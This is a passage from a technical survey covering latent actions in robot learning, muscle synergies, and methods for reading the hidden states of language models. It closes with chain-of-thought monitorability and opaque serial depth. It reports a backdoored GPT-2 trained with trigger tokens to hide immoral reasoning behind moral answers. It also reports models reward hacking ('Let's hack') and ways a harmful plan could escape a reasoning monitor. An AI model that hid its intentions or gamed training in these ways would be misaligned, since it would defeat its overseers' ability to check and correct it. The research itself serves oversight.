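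Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) allowed only eight codes in *Genie*, an 11-billion-parameter model they trained on 30,000 hours of internet video of two-dimensional platform games. The model turns a single picture into a playable game. The player picks one of the codes, and the model generates the next frame. Players first have to find out what each code does, as with an unfamiliar controller, but each code's meaning stays the same from one picture to the next.

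The codes also worked in CoinRun, a test game that was almost certainly absent from the training videos. Bruce and colleagues used the inverse model to assign codes to videos of expert play, then trained a policy to predict those codes. With 200 labelled examples to match codes to real actions, the policy scored as well as one trained directly on the expert's actions. It needed few labels because the game has only a handful of actions, so matching codes to them takes little more than a lookup table.

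### From codes to robot commands

Robots need precise continuous commands, which makes the last step harder. Ye, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos*, describe a three-stage method called LAPA:

1. An inverse and a forward model learn a code made of four symbols, each from a list of eight. This allows 8⁴ = 4,096 codes, or 12 bits. One OpenVLA command, with seven choices among 256 bins, takes 56 bits.
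2. The inverse model labels every video frame with a code. A 7-billion-parameter vision-language model learns to predict that code from the current image and a written instruction.
3. A new output layer for robot commands replaces the one for codes, and the model trains on a small set of demonstrations with recorded commands.

"Latent Action Pretraining from Videos" measures how much its method, LAPA, reduces the need for recorded commands in Language Table, a simulation where an arm pushes blocks. Of 181,000 recordings, only 1,000 kept their commands. LAPA succeeded 62.0% of the time, compared with 15.6% for the same model without pretraining and 77.0% for one pretrained with all the commands. LAPA therefore achieved about three quarters of the gain from pretraining with all the commands. When the pretraining videos showed real robots and the test was still in simulation, LAPA succeeded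 33.6% of the time and the model pretrained with commands 64.8%, so LAPA achieved only about a third of the gain.

On a real Franka arm, they fine-tuned each model on 150 demonstrations for each of three tasks and ran 54 trials, with partial credit for unfinished tasks:

| Pretraining data | With recorded commands | With latent actions |
|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 (one type of robot) | 32.6% | 36.8% |
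| Open X-Embodiment (many robots) | 43.9% | 50.1% |
| Videos of people | – | 34.0% |

Without pretraining, the score was 21.2%. OpenVLA, which scored 43.9%, has a different base model. The gaps in the first two rows amount to only two or three trials, so the safest conclusion is that latent actions did about as well as recorded commands. The result in the last row is more striking because the model's training included no robot footage before fine-tuning.

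LAPA was weaker at fine movements. In the picking task, it reached the object more often than OpenVLA (83% versus 67%), but it often closed the gripper too early. Ye and colleagues suggest that a larger set of codes might help.

In *UniVLA*, Bu, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to separate the task from everything else in the picture. They first give the written instruction to both the inverse and the forward model. The instruction already describes the task, so the codes tend to capture the rest, such as camera movement or a new object. They then freeze this first codebook, remove the instruction and add a second set of codes, which has to supply the task information the instruction had provided. The policy learns to predict only this second set. A small decoder of about 12 million parameters combines the policy's hidden states for the codes and the image and outputs an action chunk.

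On the LIBERO simulation, UniVLA averaged 95.2% and OpenVLA 76.5%. Pretrained only on videos of people, UniVLA still reached 88.7%. On one group of tasks, it scored 86.3% after training on five demonstrations per task, while OpenVLA scored 79.2% with all 50.

The decoder explains much of this lead. When UniVLA instead wrote its commands as bins, one at a time, as OpenVLA does, its average fell to 73.6%. A better test of the codes is to keep the human videos and the policy design the same and change only which codes the policy learns:

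| Codes | LIBERO average | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All visual changes, as in Genie | 82.3% | 69.6% |
| First set (everything but the task) | 56.5% | 0.2% |
| Second set (the task) | 88.7% | 79.4% |

UniVLA beat a version of LAPA with the same base model and decoder by 36.7 percentage points on a real robot arm, with 20 to 80 demonstrations per task. *From Pixels to Tokens* (2026) also held the robot model fixed and found that latent actions from images added 8.4 to 10.8 points on LIBERO's long tasks. On RoboTwin 2.0, another simulated benchmark, codes made from real commands helped more.

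### When the camera moves more than the hand

The training loss does not distinguish changes the agent caused from other changes in the video. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analysed a linear version of the method and connected it to principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions in which they vary most. Suppose a hand moves 1 cm left or right between frames, the camera shifts the picture by 3 cm either way, and the code has room for only one of these movements. Training favours encoding the camera's movement because that leaves an average squared error of 1, compared with 9 if the code describes the hand.

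*Flowing With Purpose* (2026) points out that this does little harm in robot datasets, where hardly anything moves except the robot. But in video of people, Ye and colleagues found that some of LAPA's codes represented changes in camera angle.

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested the problem in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, using four simulated bodies that run, hop or walk. They added moving video backgrounds, camera shake and changes in the body's colour. With these distractors, LAPO did worse than a policy trained only on the few labelled recordings. Real commands became much easier to recover from the code when the researchers predicted vectors instead of pixels, compared frames up to ten steps apart and enlarged the code from 128 to 8,192 numbers. But the resulting policy was only slightly better than one trained on the labelled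 recordings alone.

What helped most was to use those labels earlier. Everyone needs some labelled data for the last step, so Nikulin and colleagues also used it while learning the code, by adding a term of the form

‖a − Wz‖²

where a is the real command and W is a learned matrix. With labels for 2.5% of the data, the policy reached 44% of the performance of one trained on all the labels, about four times as much as without this term. However, when they learned the code from three of the bodies and tested it on the fourth, the result was no better than training from scratch on the labels. That is a warning for anyone hoping to transfer from people to robots, though a running cheetah and a walking humanoid probably have less in common than a hand and a gripper.

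They also dispute the value of a narrow code. Removing quantisation improved the codes on clean video, and they saw no sign of the inverse model copying the second frame. In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested for copying more directly and found it in LAPA, which uses quantisation. They took pairs of frames from robot recordings, along with versions showing another robot making the same movement. The inverse model received the original first frame and the second frame showing the other robot. The forward model then received the resulting code and the original first frame. If the code had described only movement, the prediction would have shown the original robot in its new position. Instead it looked like the other robot, so a narrow code doesn't reliably exclude appearance.

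### Cures for distraction

Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, use a segmentation model to find the agent's pixels, and count prediction errors only there:

L = ‖M ⊙ (ô′ − o′)‖² / |M|

M is 1 on the agent's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and |M| is the number of agent pixels. Both networks still receive the full picture, so they can take account of a cup the gripper is about to touch. The table compares this method, MaskLAM, with others, as a percentage of the expert's score:

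| Method | Extra information | Moving bodies, clean | Moving bodies, distractors | Robot arm, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | None | 24% | 8% | 64% |
| LAOF | Estimated motion of each pixel | 7% | 9% | 58% |
| LAPO-Slots | Scene split into objects | 13% | 5% | 83% |
| LAOM with labels | Some real commands | 61% | 57% | 78% |
| MaskLAM | Agent's outline | 51% | 38% | 84% |

MaskLAM also doubled LAPO's score on clean video, so resistance to distractors is only part of its advantage. These figures use perfect outlines from the simulator. With outlines from the segmentation model, the 38% fell to 36%. Camera shake moves the agent's pixels too, so a mask can't fully remove it, which may be why real commands still helped more on the moving bodies.

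Another remedy uses two views of the same movement. The inverse model computes a code from one view, and the forward model uses it to predict the next frame in the other. The arm's movement helps with that prediction, but camera shake in the first view doesn't. Lee and colleagues proved for linear models that this favours changes common to both views, and that predicting real commands also makes codes more consistent. They report that such remedies also reduced the copying on real robot video. MVP-LAM applies the two-view idea to recordings from several cameras, and *GWM-VLA* (2026) describes another method, villa-X, that also predicts the robot's own joint readings.

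Later work in 2026 gives the inverse model a different input, because the usual loss doesn't specify which changes belong in the code. *Reconstructing Is Not Acting* (2026) first extracts a "dynamics state" from each frame's features, and *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (2026) infers actions from a compact representation of the agent.

Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, accept that varied internet video needs richer codes. They found that continuous codes with a limit on their information captured the actions in these videos, while vector quantisation did not. They also trained a small network to turn known robot commands into latent actions. This let a planner use the video-trained world model about as well as a world model trained with commands.

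### Does the body use codes like these?

A muscle synergy is a fixed pattern of activity across several muscles. Researchers record electrical activity from many muscles and look for a few patterns w whose weighted sum reproduces it:

m = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + …

For example, two synergies, w₁ = (1, 0.5, 0) and w₂ = (0, 0.5, 1), can control three muscles. Setting c₁ to 0.6 and c₂ to 0.2 gives activities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. This takes two numbers instead of three, but the body can no longer use the first or third muscle without the second. "Motor primitive" is a broader term for any building block of movement, including patterns with a set timing.

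A few synergies account for most muscle activity in many tasks and species, but researchers disagree about why. *On neuromechanical approaches for the study of biological and robotic grasp* distinguishes "prescriptive" synergies, which the nervous system uses to control muscles, from "descriptive" ones, which only summarise the recordings. Only a limited set of movements can achieve a given task, so finding a few patterns can't settle which kind they are.

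Kutch and Valero-Cuevas (2012), in *Challenges and New Approaches to Proving the Existence of Muscle Synergies*, showed how synergies could appear without the nervous system grouping muscles together. Using cadavers and computer models, they found that the mechanics of a limb allow muscle lengths to change together in only a few ways. When they then assumed that each muscle independently resists being stretched, the simulated muscle activity still contained synergies. *Modularity in motor control*, an editorial on a collection of studies, cites evidence that the synergies researchers find also depend on which muscles they record.

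This is a strong objection to inferring neural units from muscle recordings alone, but other evidence comes from the nervous system. *Neuromuscular control* describes spinal neurons that connect directly to the motor neurons of several muscles. *The neural origin of muscle synergies* replies to Kutch and Valero-Cuevas with studies of infants, whose walking develops mainly by adding new patterns to a few present at birth. *Muscle synergies are associated with intermuscular coherence and cortico-synergy coherence* links synergies to rhythms shared among muscles and between muscles and the brain.

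In the most informative experiment, described in *Effort minimization and synergistic muscle recruitment for three-dimensional force generation*, people used their muscle activity to control a virtual force, and the experimenters changed which muscles produced which force. People adapted more slowly when the new arrangement was incompatible with their synergies. Because the force was virtual, mechanics alone wouldn't obviously predict this. The result supports neural grouping but doesn't show that it is innate, since long habit could have the same effect.

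### What artificial controllers borrowed

In 2018 Josh Merel and colleagues at DeepMind introduced neural probabilistic motor primitives for a simulated humanoid. They trained many controllers, each to imitate a short recording of human movement, and compressed them into one network:

zₜ = encoder(upcoming poses, zₜ₋₁)

aₜ = decoder(zₜ, current state)

The latent vector z describes the intended movement, and the decoder turns it into commands for the joints. For a new task, another network learns to choose z while the decoder stays fixed, so training starts from plausible movements instead of random twitches. The method resembles latent actions, except that the decoder learns from real commands in the simulator. It uses the principle of reusable movements but not measured synergies, and the humanoid has motors instead of muscles.

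In 2023, Cameron Berg, Vittorio Caggiano and Vikash Kumar brought this work closer to biology by using simulated hands and legs driven by muscles. They extracted synergies from controllers that had learned easy tasks and used them to learn harder ones, including walking over uneven ground. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this with the same amount of practice. This is good evidence that synergies can speed up learning, though it doesn't show whether animals use them that way.

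Having fewer controls also has drawbacks. *Muscle Synergies Heavily Influence the Neural Control of Arm Endpoint Stiffness* argues that, whatever their origin, synergies reduce the number of muscles that can be controlled independently, which affects how stiff the arm can be and how much energy it uses. *Modularity in motor control* describes simulations by de Rugy and colleagues of a task in which people aim a force in two dimensions. Replacing the full muscle patterns with synergies caused substantial aiming errors, and the number of synergies needed to approximate the best pattern grew with the number of dimensions in the task.

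## Reading what latent states contain

Information that researchers decode from a neural network may play no part in its reasoning, just as a pattern found in muscle recordings may summarise movement without controlling it. If someone reads the number 30 from a hidden state, this shows that an outsider can extract the number, but not that the model uses it to reach its answer or that it completely describes what the state contains. Most of the methods below test only whether information can be extracted.

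| Method | What the researcher does | What a clear result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | Passes the state through the model's own output layer | Certain words are easy to read from the state |
| Trained probe | Trains a small classifier to predict a property from the state | The property, or something that goes with it, is present |
| Translation into text | Trains a language model to describe the state | Several properties are present, if the text holds up |
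| Intervention | Changes the state and checks the answer | The model's answer depends on what changed |

None of the four can show that a description is complete.

### Decoding one problem

Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku. Over a weekend she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. How long does she spend on them? The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

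Dilgren and Wiegreffe gave this problem to a GPT-2 model trained with Coconut, which gave the answer 70 without writing any steps. They projected seven of its hidden states onto the vocabulary: the six it feeds back as thoughts and the one it computes after the last thought.

| State | Top-ranked word | Others in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer marker | 3, 10, 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 20, 300 |
| 3 | End-of-text marker | whereas, plus |
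| 4 | Answer marker | 5, 8, 20 |
| 5 | 40 | 44, 4 |
| 6 | Answer marker | 30, 332 |
| 7 | 70 | 74, 370 |

The states seem to follow the written solution. State 1 contains the two numbers for the crosswords, and state 2 contains their product. States 4 and 5 do the same for the sudokus, 30 reappears in state 6, and the total appears in state 7. But only someone who already knows the solution can easily see this. The lists also contain 20, 44 and 332, and arithmetic signs rarely appear in such projections.

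### How often a whole solution appears

To check this at scale, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a search that works backwards from the answer. For Carmen's problem, it looks for 30 and 40 among the top ten words at positions before the one where 70 appears, then for the numbers that produce them. They ran it on 1,194 GSM8K problems with four models, the Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B.

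For Coconut with GPT-2, the search found the reference solution in 54% of correctly answered problems. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and also letting the search use starting numbers from the question raised it to 93%. With both changes, the rates for the other three models were 65% to 71%. Without the numbers from the question, their rates were only 8% to 17%, because their states contain intermediate results but usually not the numbers used to compute them.

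As a control, the search looked for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. Even with five tries per problem, it found one only 2% to 8% of the time, so solutions rarely appear in the top-ten lists by chance. When the model answered incorrectly, the search still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time, although an incorrect one was encoded more strongly.

A second method needs no reference solution. It takes the highest-ranked whole number at each state, lists the calculations that could have produced it, and tests them by changing the question. If state 2 contains 10 × 3, changing the crossword time to 12 minutes should change the 30 to 36. Each step gets three such tests. On 460 suitable problems, the method found a solution whose steps each passed at least one test for 93% of the correct answers from Coconut with GPT-2. The share fell to 84% when each step had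 to pass at least two tests and to 67% when it had to pass all three. For wrong answers, the share was up to 62 percentage points lower.

That gap makes a failed search a useful warning sign, but it means the method works worst on the answers people most need to explain. The results also depend on the model. Changing the base model from GPT-2 to Llama changed CODI's results by at most 8 points but lowered Coconut's by up to 49. Both methods train on written solutions, which probably encourages latent states that resemble those solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that projection may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining.

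### Readable numbers without the supposed mechanism

Changing the question shows that a state tracks the right quantity, but not that the model needs the state. Aswal and colleagues repeated the projection on their GPT-2 model with pause tokens, a model that does not feed its states back in as input. Its states matched intermediate results from the reference solutions more often than CODI's did. A GPT-2 model trained only on written reasoning also showed some of the alternating pattern that earlier researchers had taken as a sign of CODI's hidden scratchpad. In every model, the order of the states matched the order of the steps much less closely at later steps.

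A pause-token model can still calculate at the pause positions, so the numbers read from them may be real intermediate results. But these numbers, like the supposed signs of graph search, don't depend on feeding vectors back into the model.

Experiments by Cywiński and colleagues in 2025, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe summarise, give better evidence that CODI uses what its latent states contain. On three-step problems, CODI stores the first two intermediate results in its third and fifth vectors, and activation patching confirmed that the model needs them. But Liang and Pan found in 2026 that CODI leaves out the middle results in longer chains and computes the final step at the answer position, after the last thought, so someone who read only the thoughts would miss part of the calculation.

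### Predicting whether an answer will be right

Projection can find only what resembles a word. A probe can look for any property that a researcher can label. The simplest version gives each number in the state z a weight, adds a constant b and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

With w = (2, −1), b = 0 and z = (1, 0.5), the total is 1.5 and the probability is 82%.

In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) used a somewhat larger classifier on Huginn, the looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. For each training problem, they started the loop from five different random states and recorded the 32 states that followed. The classifier learned to predict from these 32 states whether the answer would be correct.

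They measured the classifier's success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier's AUROC was close to 1.0 on SVAMP's word problems and about 0.8 on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. AUROC rose as the classifier received more of the loops, then levelled off.

Part of the classifier's success may come from recognising easy problems, which the model usually gets right. But when Du and colleagues used it to choose among several attempts at the same problem, accuracy improved, so it must also detect something about the individual attempt, though it doesn't identify what went wrong.

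### Looking for a hidden intention

*Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) tests whether a probe can detect harmful reasoning behind a harmless answer. Ramjee used Coconut to train GPT-2 on 12,000 social situations, each with five steps of moral and five of immoral reasoning written by GPT-4o. The training used two trigger tokens. The first "arms" the model. When it is present, training pairs the prompt with immoral reasoning but a moral answer. The second makes the model give an immoral answer, but only if the model is armed.

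| Condition | Triggers | Reasoning in training | Moral answers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Moral | 94.2% |
| Armed | Arming | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Control | Release | Moral | 93.8% |
| Released | Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

Ramjee trained linear probes to distinguish the released condition from the control, where the answers differ, then tested whether the same probes could distinguish the armed condition from the baseline, where nearly all the answers are moral. AUROC fell steadily from 0.951 at the first thought to 0.651 at the sixth. Ramjee interprets this as a plan that the model forms early and then suppresses.

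The probe may simply be detecting traces of the arming trigger, which appears in the released and armed prompts but not in the other two. Such a probe would pass the same test, and the traces could also fade with distance from the prompt. Adding an equally rare token that doesn't affect the reasoning would help to separate the explanations. The experiment does show that a model can be in a state where one extra token leads to harmful behaviour, and that its ordinary answers don't reveal this. It is weaker evidence that the probe detects an intention, and misbehaviour that develops without a planted trigger may be very different.

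### A linear map, and edits to larger models

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, from June 2026, applied Coconut and CODI to three larger models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each with six latent vectors. Using 1,000 GSM8K problems, the researchers trained a linear map from these vectors to a model's hidden states at the end of each written step. The mapping raised the vectors' cosine similarity to those states by 0.61. When the researchers instead projected the vectors onto the vocabulary, the top-ranked word matched the written step 38% of the time.

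The paper calls the vectors "faithful" encodings of the reasoning, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Hidden states often share a large common component, so a map that always returned the average hidden state of the written steps might also score well. Comparing the map's score with that of the unmapped vectors doesn't rule this out.

Its interventions give a better idea of how much the vectors matter:

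| Change to the vectors | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all six | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
| Rotate an early vector towards one from a similar solved problem | 21.5% |
| Move an early vector in the direction that favours the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Replace all six with vectors from another problem | 2.5% |

Nearly nine in ten answers stayed the same without any vectors. The targeted edits had more effect than removal, but the last of them used the correct answer to choose its direction. That edit shows that an early vector can steer the output, as a well-chosen change to many internal states might, but it is little evidence of what the vector normally does. The paper also describes the swap between problems as transferring a reasoning plan. That is hard to accept because the swap changed only 2.5% of answers, compared with 95% when the researchers swapped written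 reasoning.

The researchers then used similar edits to improve accuracy on arithmetic and commonsense questions by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. With Coconut on Qwen3-8B, for example, the best edit raised GSM8K accuracy from 50.4% to 52.2%.

### Thoughts that come with a decoder

A designer can train latent vectors to be readable instead of searching for a way to read them after training. Zhao and colleagues train one model both to answer a question using its latent vectors and to write out the reasoning steps from those vectors alone. Without the question or picture, the model can't simply solve the problem again when it writes the steps. But the answer can still come directly from the question, without depending on the reasoning the steps describe.

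*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) tested how often this happens in FLaRe, a model published in October. An encoder compresses a written solution, reduced to bare equations, into eight vectors of 512 numbers each. A decoder with 3 billion parameters learns to turn the vectors back into equations. A separate model based on Llama-3.2-1B then learns to produce such vectors from the question alone, starting from noise and refining it by flow matching, the method π₀ uses for robot movements. This model answers from the vectors without using the decoder, which lets people inspect them.

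With 32 vectors instead of eight, an early version reconstructed 99.4% of solutions exactly, up from 96.8%, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 47.1% to 25.4%. The model had to get more detail right when it produced the vectors itself. Ouali and colleagues added noise and wrong tokens while training the encoder and decoder, so that slightly different vectors would still decode to the same solution.

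In the final model, the decoded text contained all the reference results in the right order for 46% of questions after the first training stage and 49% after the second. Projection recovered them for 39% of questions with CODI and 19% with Coconut.

The most useful experiment checks whether the answer agrees with the decoded thought. Suppose Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the question is how old he will be in 3 years. The answer is 21. If Ann is 8, it is 19. The experimenters ran the model on the second version, copied its vectors into a run on the first, and checked whether the answer changed to 19. These are the results for pairs where the changed number affects an intermediate step:

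| Model | Decoded thought shows the new values | Answer matches the new version | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 24.8% | 40.3% | 16.1% |
| Coconut | 44.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| FLaRe, first stage | 81.0% | 44.1% | 40.5% |
| FLaRe, second stage | 81.5% | 44.1% | 41.8% |

With Coconut, the new values were often readable but rarely affected the answer. CODI's answer often changed without projection showing why. When FLaRe's answer followed the copied vectors, the decoded text showed the new values more than 90% of the time.

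FLaRe's answer still didn't match the new version in more than half the cases, mostly because the copied vectors contained a mistake. A fairer comparison uses only pairs where the model solves both versions unaided. On those pairs, the answer followed the copied vectors 91% of the time after the first stage and 76% after the second, compared with 68% for CODI and 19% for Coconut. The second stage, in which the model trains on its own successful attempts, raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.3% to 59.1% but made the model's answers follow its readable thoughts less closely.

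A decoder can also make a thought look better than it is. The decoded text had the right answer 62.6% of the time, 3.5 percentage points more than the model's own answers. Ouali and colleagues explain that the decoder can turn a slightly faulty vector into a well-formed solution. A person reading that solution would see correct reasoning that the model failed to use.

### From a hidden state to a paragraph and back

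FLaRe's decoder learned from known solutions, but for most hidden states in a large language model nobody knows the correct description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a method from Anthropic that does without one. It works on ordinary models that reason in words, and uses two modified copies of the model under study:

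1. The original model processes a text, and the researchers record its hidden state h at one token, from a layer in the middle or later part of the stack.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word embedding and writes a few short paragraphs, z.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only z and tries to recover h.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error. It also uses reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to write text that leads to a small error.

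The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the verbaliser and reconstructor first learn from summaries of many texts, written by Claude Opus 4.5. The verbaliser learns to write each summary from the hidden state at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learns to produce that hidden state from the summary. A further penalty helps keep the explanations readable during reinforcement learning.

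The researchers measure success as the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus L divided by the average squared distance of hidden states from their mean. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The summaries alone scored 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised the score to 0.6 to 0.8.

They also tested whether the text is related to the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the explanation mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers edited the explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". They reconstructed a hidden state from each version and added the scaled difference to the model's real state. "Mouse" and "house" then became the most common endings. The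 steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an account for general readers, describes a more practical test. An automated auditor had to find the hidden motive that Anthropic had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. It failed in most attempts, but it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with these explanations and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

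### Why good reconstruction does not prove the explanation true

The loss rewards text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not the text is true. Suppose 70% of the variance in a hidden state reflects the passage's topic, a historical dynasty, and 1% reflects which king the passage names. An explanation with the right dynasty and the wrong king could score 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report mistakes of this kind. In the couplet example, the explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. They find that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens are more reliable.

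The two copies train together, so they could also develop a private code in which a phrase has something other than its ordinary meaning, if that reduced the error. Starting from real summaries makes this less likely. The rabbit experiment is also some evidence against it, because editing the words according to their ordinary meaning had the expected effect. In a separate toy setting, the researchers used another edited explanation to change which responses Claude Opus 4.6 expected to be rewarded, but a few successful edits don't show that every phrase has its ordinary meaning.

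The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it may add its own guesses. If a hidden state shows that the text is about a suspicious test, the verbaliser could infer what a model would probably think about it. This matters because one of the main uses of the method is to find out whether Claude suspects it is being tested. The explanations contained signs of such suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in fewer than 1% of real conversations. Rewriting tests to be more realistic lowered the rate. These differences fit the idea that the explanations detect suspicion, but nobody can check the explanations against a record of what the model believed.

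A score of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Variance measures how much hidden states differ, regardless of how much each difference matters, so a small component could determine whether the model tells the truth but barely affect the score. Even perfect reconstruction would show only that the text and the reconstructor together preserve the information in the state, some of which the model may never use.

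Another limitation is that the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for each hidden state. According to Anthropic, this makes it impractical to run it on every token of a long transcript.

### Robots and world models

Researchers can compare a robot policy's hidden states with physical measurements, though not with a written solution. They know the arm's joint angles and, in a simulator, the position of every object, so they can train a probe to recover these from the hidden states. Earlier sections described two such tests, one for real commands in latent actions and one for verbs in movement codes. These measurements make it easier to check what information is in a robot policy's states than in a language model's, where nobody can measure a plan directly.

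Researchers can test whether a policy uses a state by changing that state and watching how the robot's arm moves. Bear Häon, Kaylene Stocking, Ian Chuang and Claire Tomlin did this in 2025 with the VLAs OpenVLA and π₀. They projected parts of the feed-forward blocks onto the vocabulary and found directions associated with words for speed and direction of movement. Strengthening those directions while the policy was running changed how the robot moved, both in the LIBERO simulation and on a real arm, without retraining. The words from the language model had therefore kept some connection to physical movement. As with the edits to latent vectors, though, strengthening a direction artificially can have an effect even if the policy doesn't normally rely on it.

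It is harder to know whether probes have found everything a latent state contains, because a probe detects only what someone thought to measure. A policy might depend on a shadow or the colour of the table, and a probe for joint angles would not reveal that.

The world model Dreamer has a decoder that shows people the future it predicts, but the world model V-JEPA 2 does not. Someone could train a decoder to draw V-JEPA 2's predictions, but it might draw a plausible cup where the state contains only a vague object, much as FLaRe's decoder repairs faulty solutions. A more direct test would change the part of the prediction that seems to represent the cup and check whether the planner chooses a different movement.

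Natural language autoencoders might work on the part of a VLA that began as a language model. They would be harder to apply to π₀'s action expert or V-JEPA 2's predictor, because neither generates text and a verbaliser would first have to be trained on paired descriptions. Captions could supply some of these descriptions, but they usually cover what is in a scene and seldom how hard or fast the gripper should close.

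## How architecture changes what a model must write down

Decoders for hidden states are still incomplete, so the text a model writes remains the easiest way to see what it is doing. How much it has to write depends partly on its architecture. A model that can compute for longer between words, through loops or continuous thoughts, may write less for people to read.

### Why hard reasoning ends up in text

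The usual argument for monitoring a model's reasoning comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about 40 researchers, many of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The most severe harms an AI could cause, such as sabotage that avoids detection, probably require long planning, and planning requires working memory.
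2. As the first section showed, only a written token carries information from a transformer's top layer back to the bottom, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through text.
3. Models learn language from human writing, so by default people can understand what they write.

A monitor, usually another language model, can therefore read the chain of thought and flag signs of misbehavior. Training usually rewards the final answer and ignores the reasoning, so a model has no direct reason to hide its intentions there. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in how their training was scored. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

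Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to write out its reasoning from its propensity to do so. If a task is hard enough, the model has to write it out. On an easy task, it may write out its plan from habit, and it could lose that habit if training penalised long answers or if it learned that someone was watching.

Even a model that has to write down its reasoning may not reveal a harmful plan. The incriminating part of the plan might be short enough to stay in the hidden states while the text contains only harmless steps. Words could also drift from their ordinary meanings, and some dangerous actions need little reasoning. The second step of the argument is true of transformers but can fail for a new architecture. Korbak and colleagues name Coconut and the looped model Huginn as designs where it might fail.

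### Counting the steps between readable points

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes this argument measurable. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can read. The Google DeepMind researchers measure it using circuit depth, the measure from complexity theory described earlier. Counting layers is simpler, but nobody agrees on what counts as a layer in an unfamiliar design.

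Each operation in the circuit either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a simple function to one number. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit first adds two pairs and then adds the two sums. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero.

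| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9. If each hidden layer had eight neurons, the two sums would take one more step each and the total would be 11. A third hidden layer of four neurons would add 4 steps. Widening a layer therefore adds little depth compared with adding another layer, which adds all of that layer's steps.

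Nine is an upper bound, since another circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps. The definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size, which is usually impractical to find. Without the size limit, any network would count as shallow, because a gigantic table could list the output for every possible input.

The same method gives these bounds for Google's open Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens in the context:

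| Model | Formula | Bound at maximum context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep. Doubling the context adds just 8 steps to the smallest model and 20 to the largest. These depths are far higher than the 470 operations that *13 Arguments* counted for a 94-layer model, because each round of additions counts as a separate step in a circuit.

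### How depth grows in other designs

For a network with L layers, vectors of D numbers and T tokens, the bounds grow as follows, up to a constant factor:

| Design | Growth of the longest unreadable path |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in words | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer with C continuous thoughts | C × L (log T + log D) |
| Text diffusion with readable drafts | Same as one pass of the network |
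| Stored vectors that the model keeps rereading and rewriting | No limit set by L, T and D |

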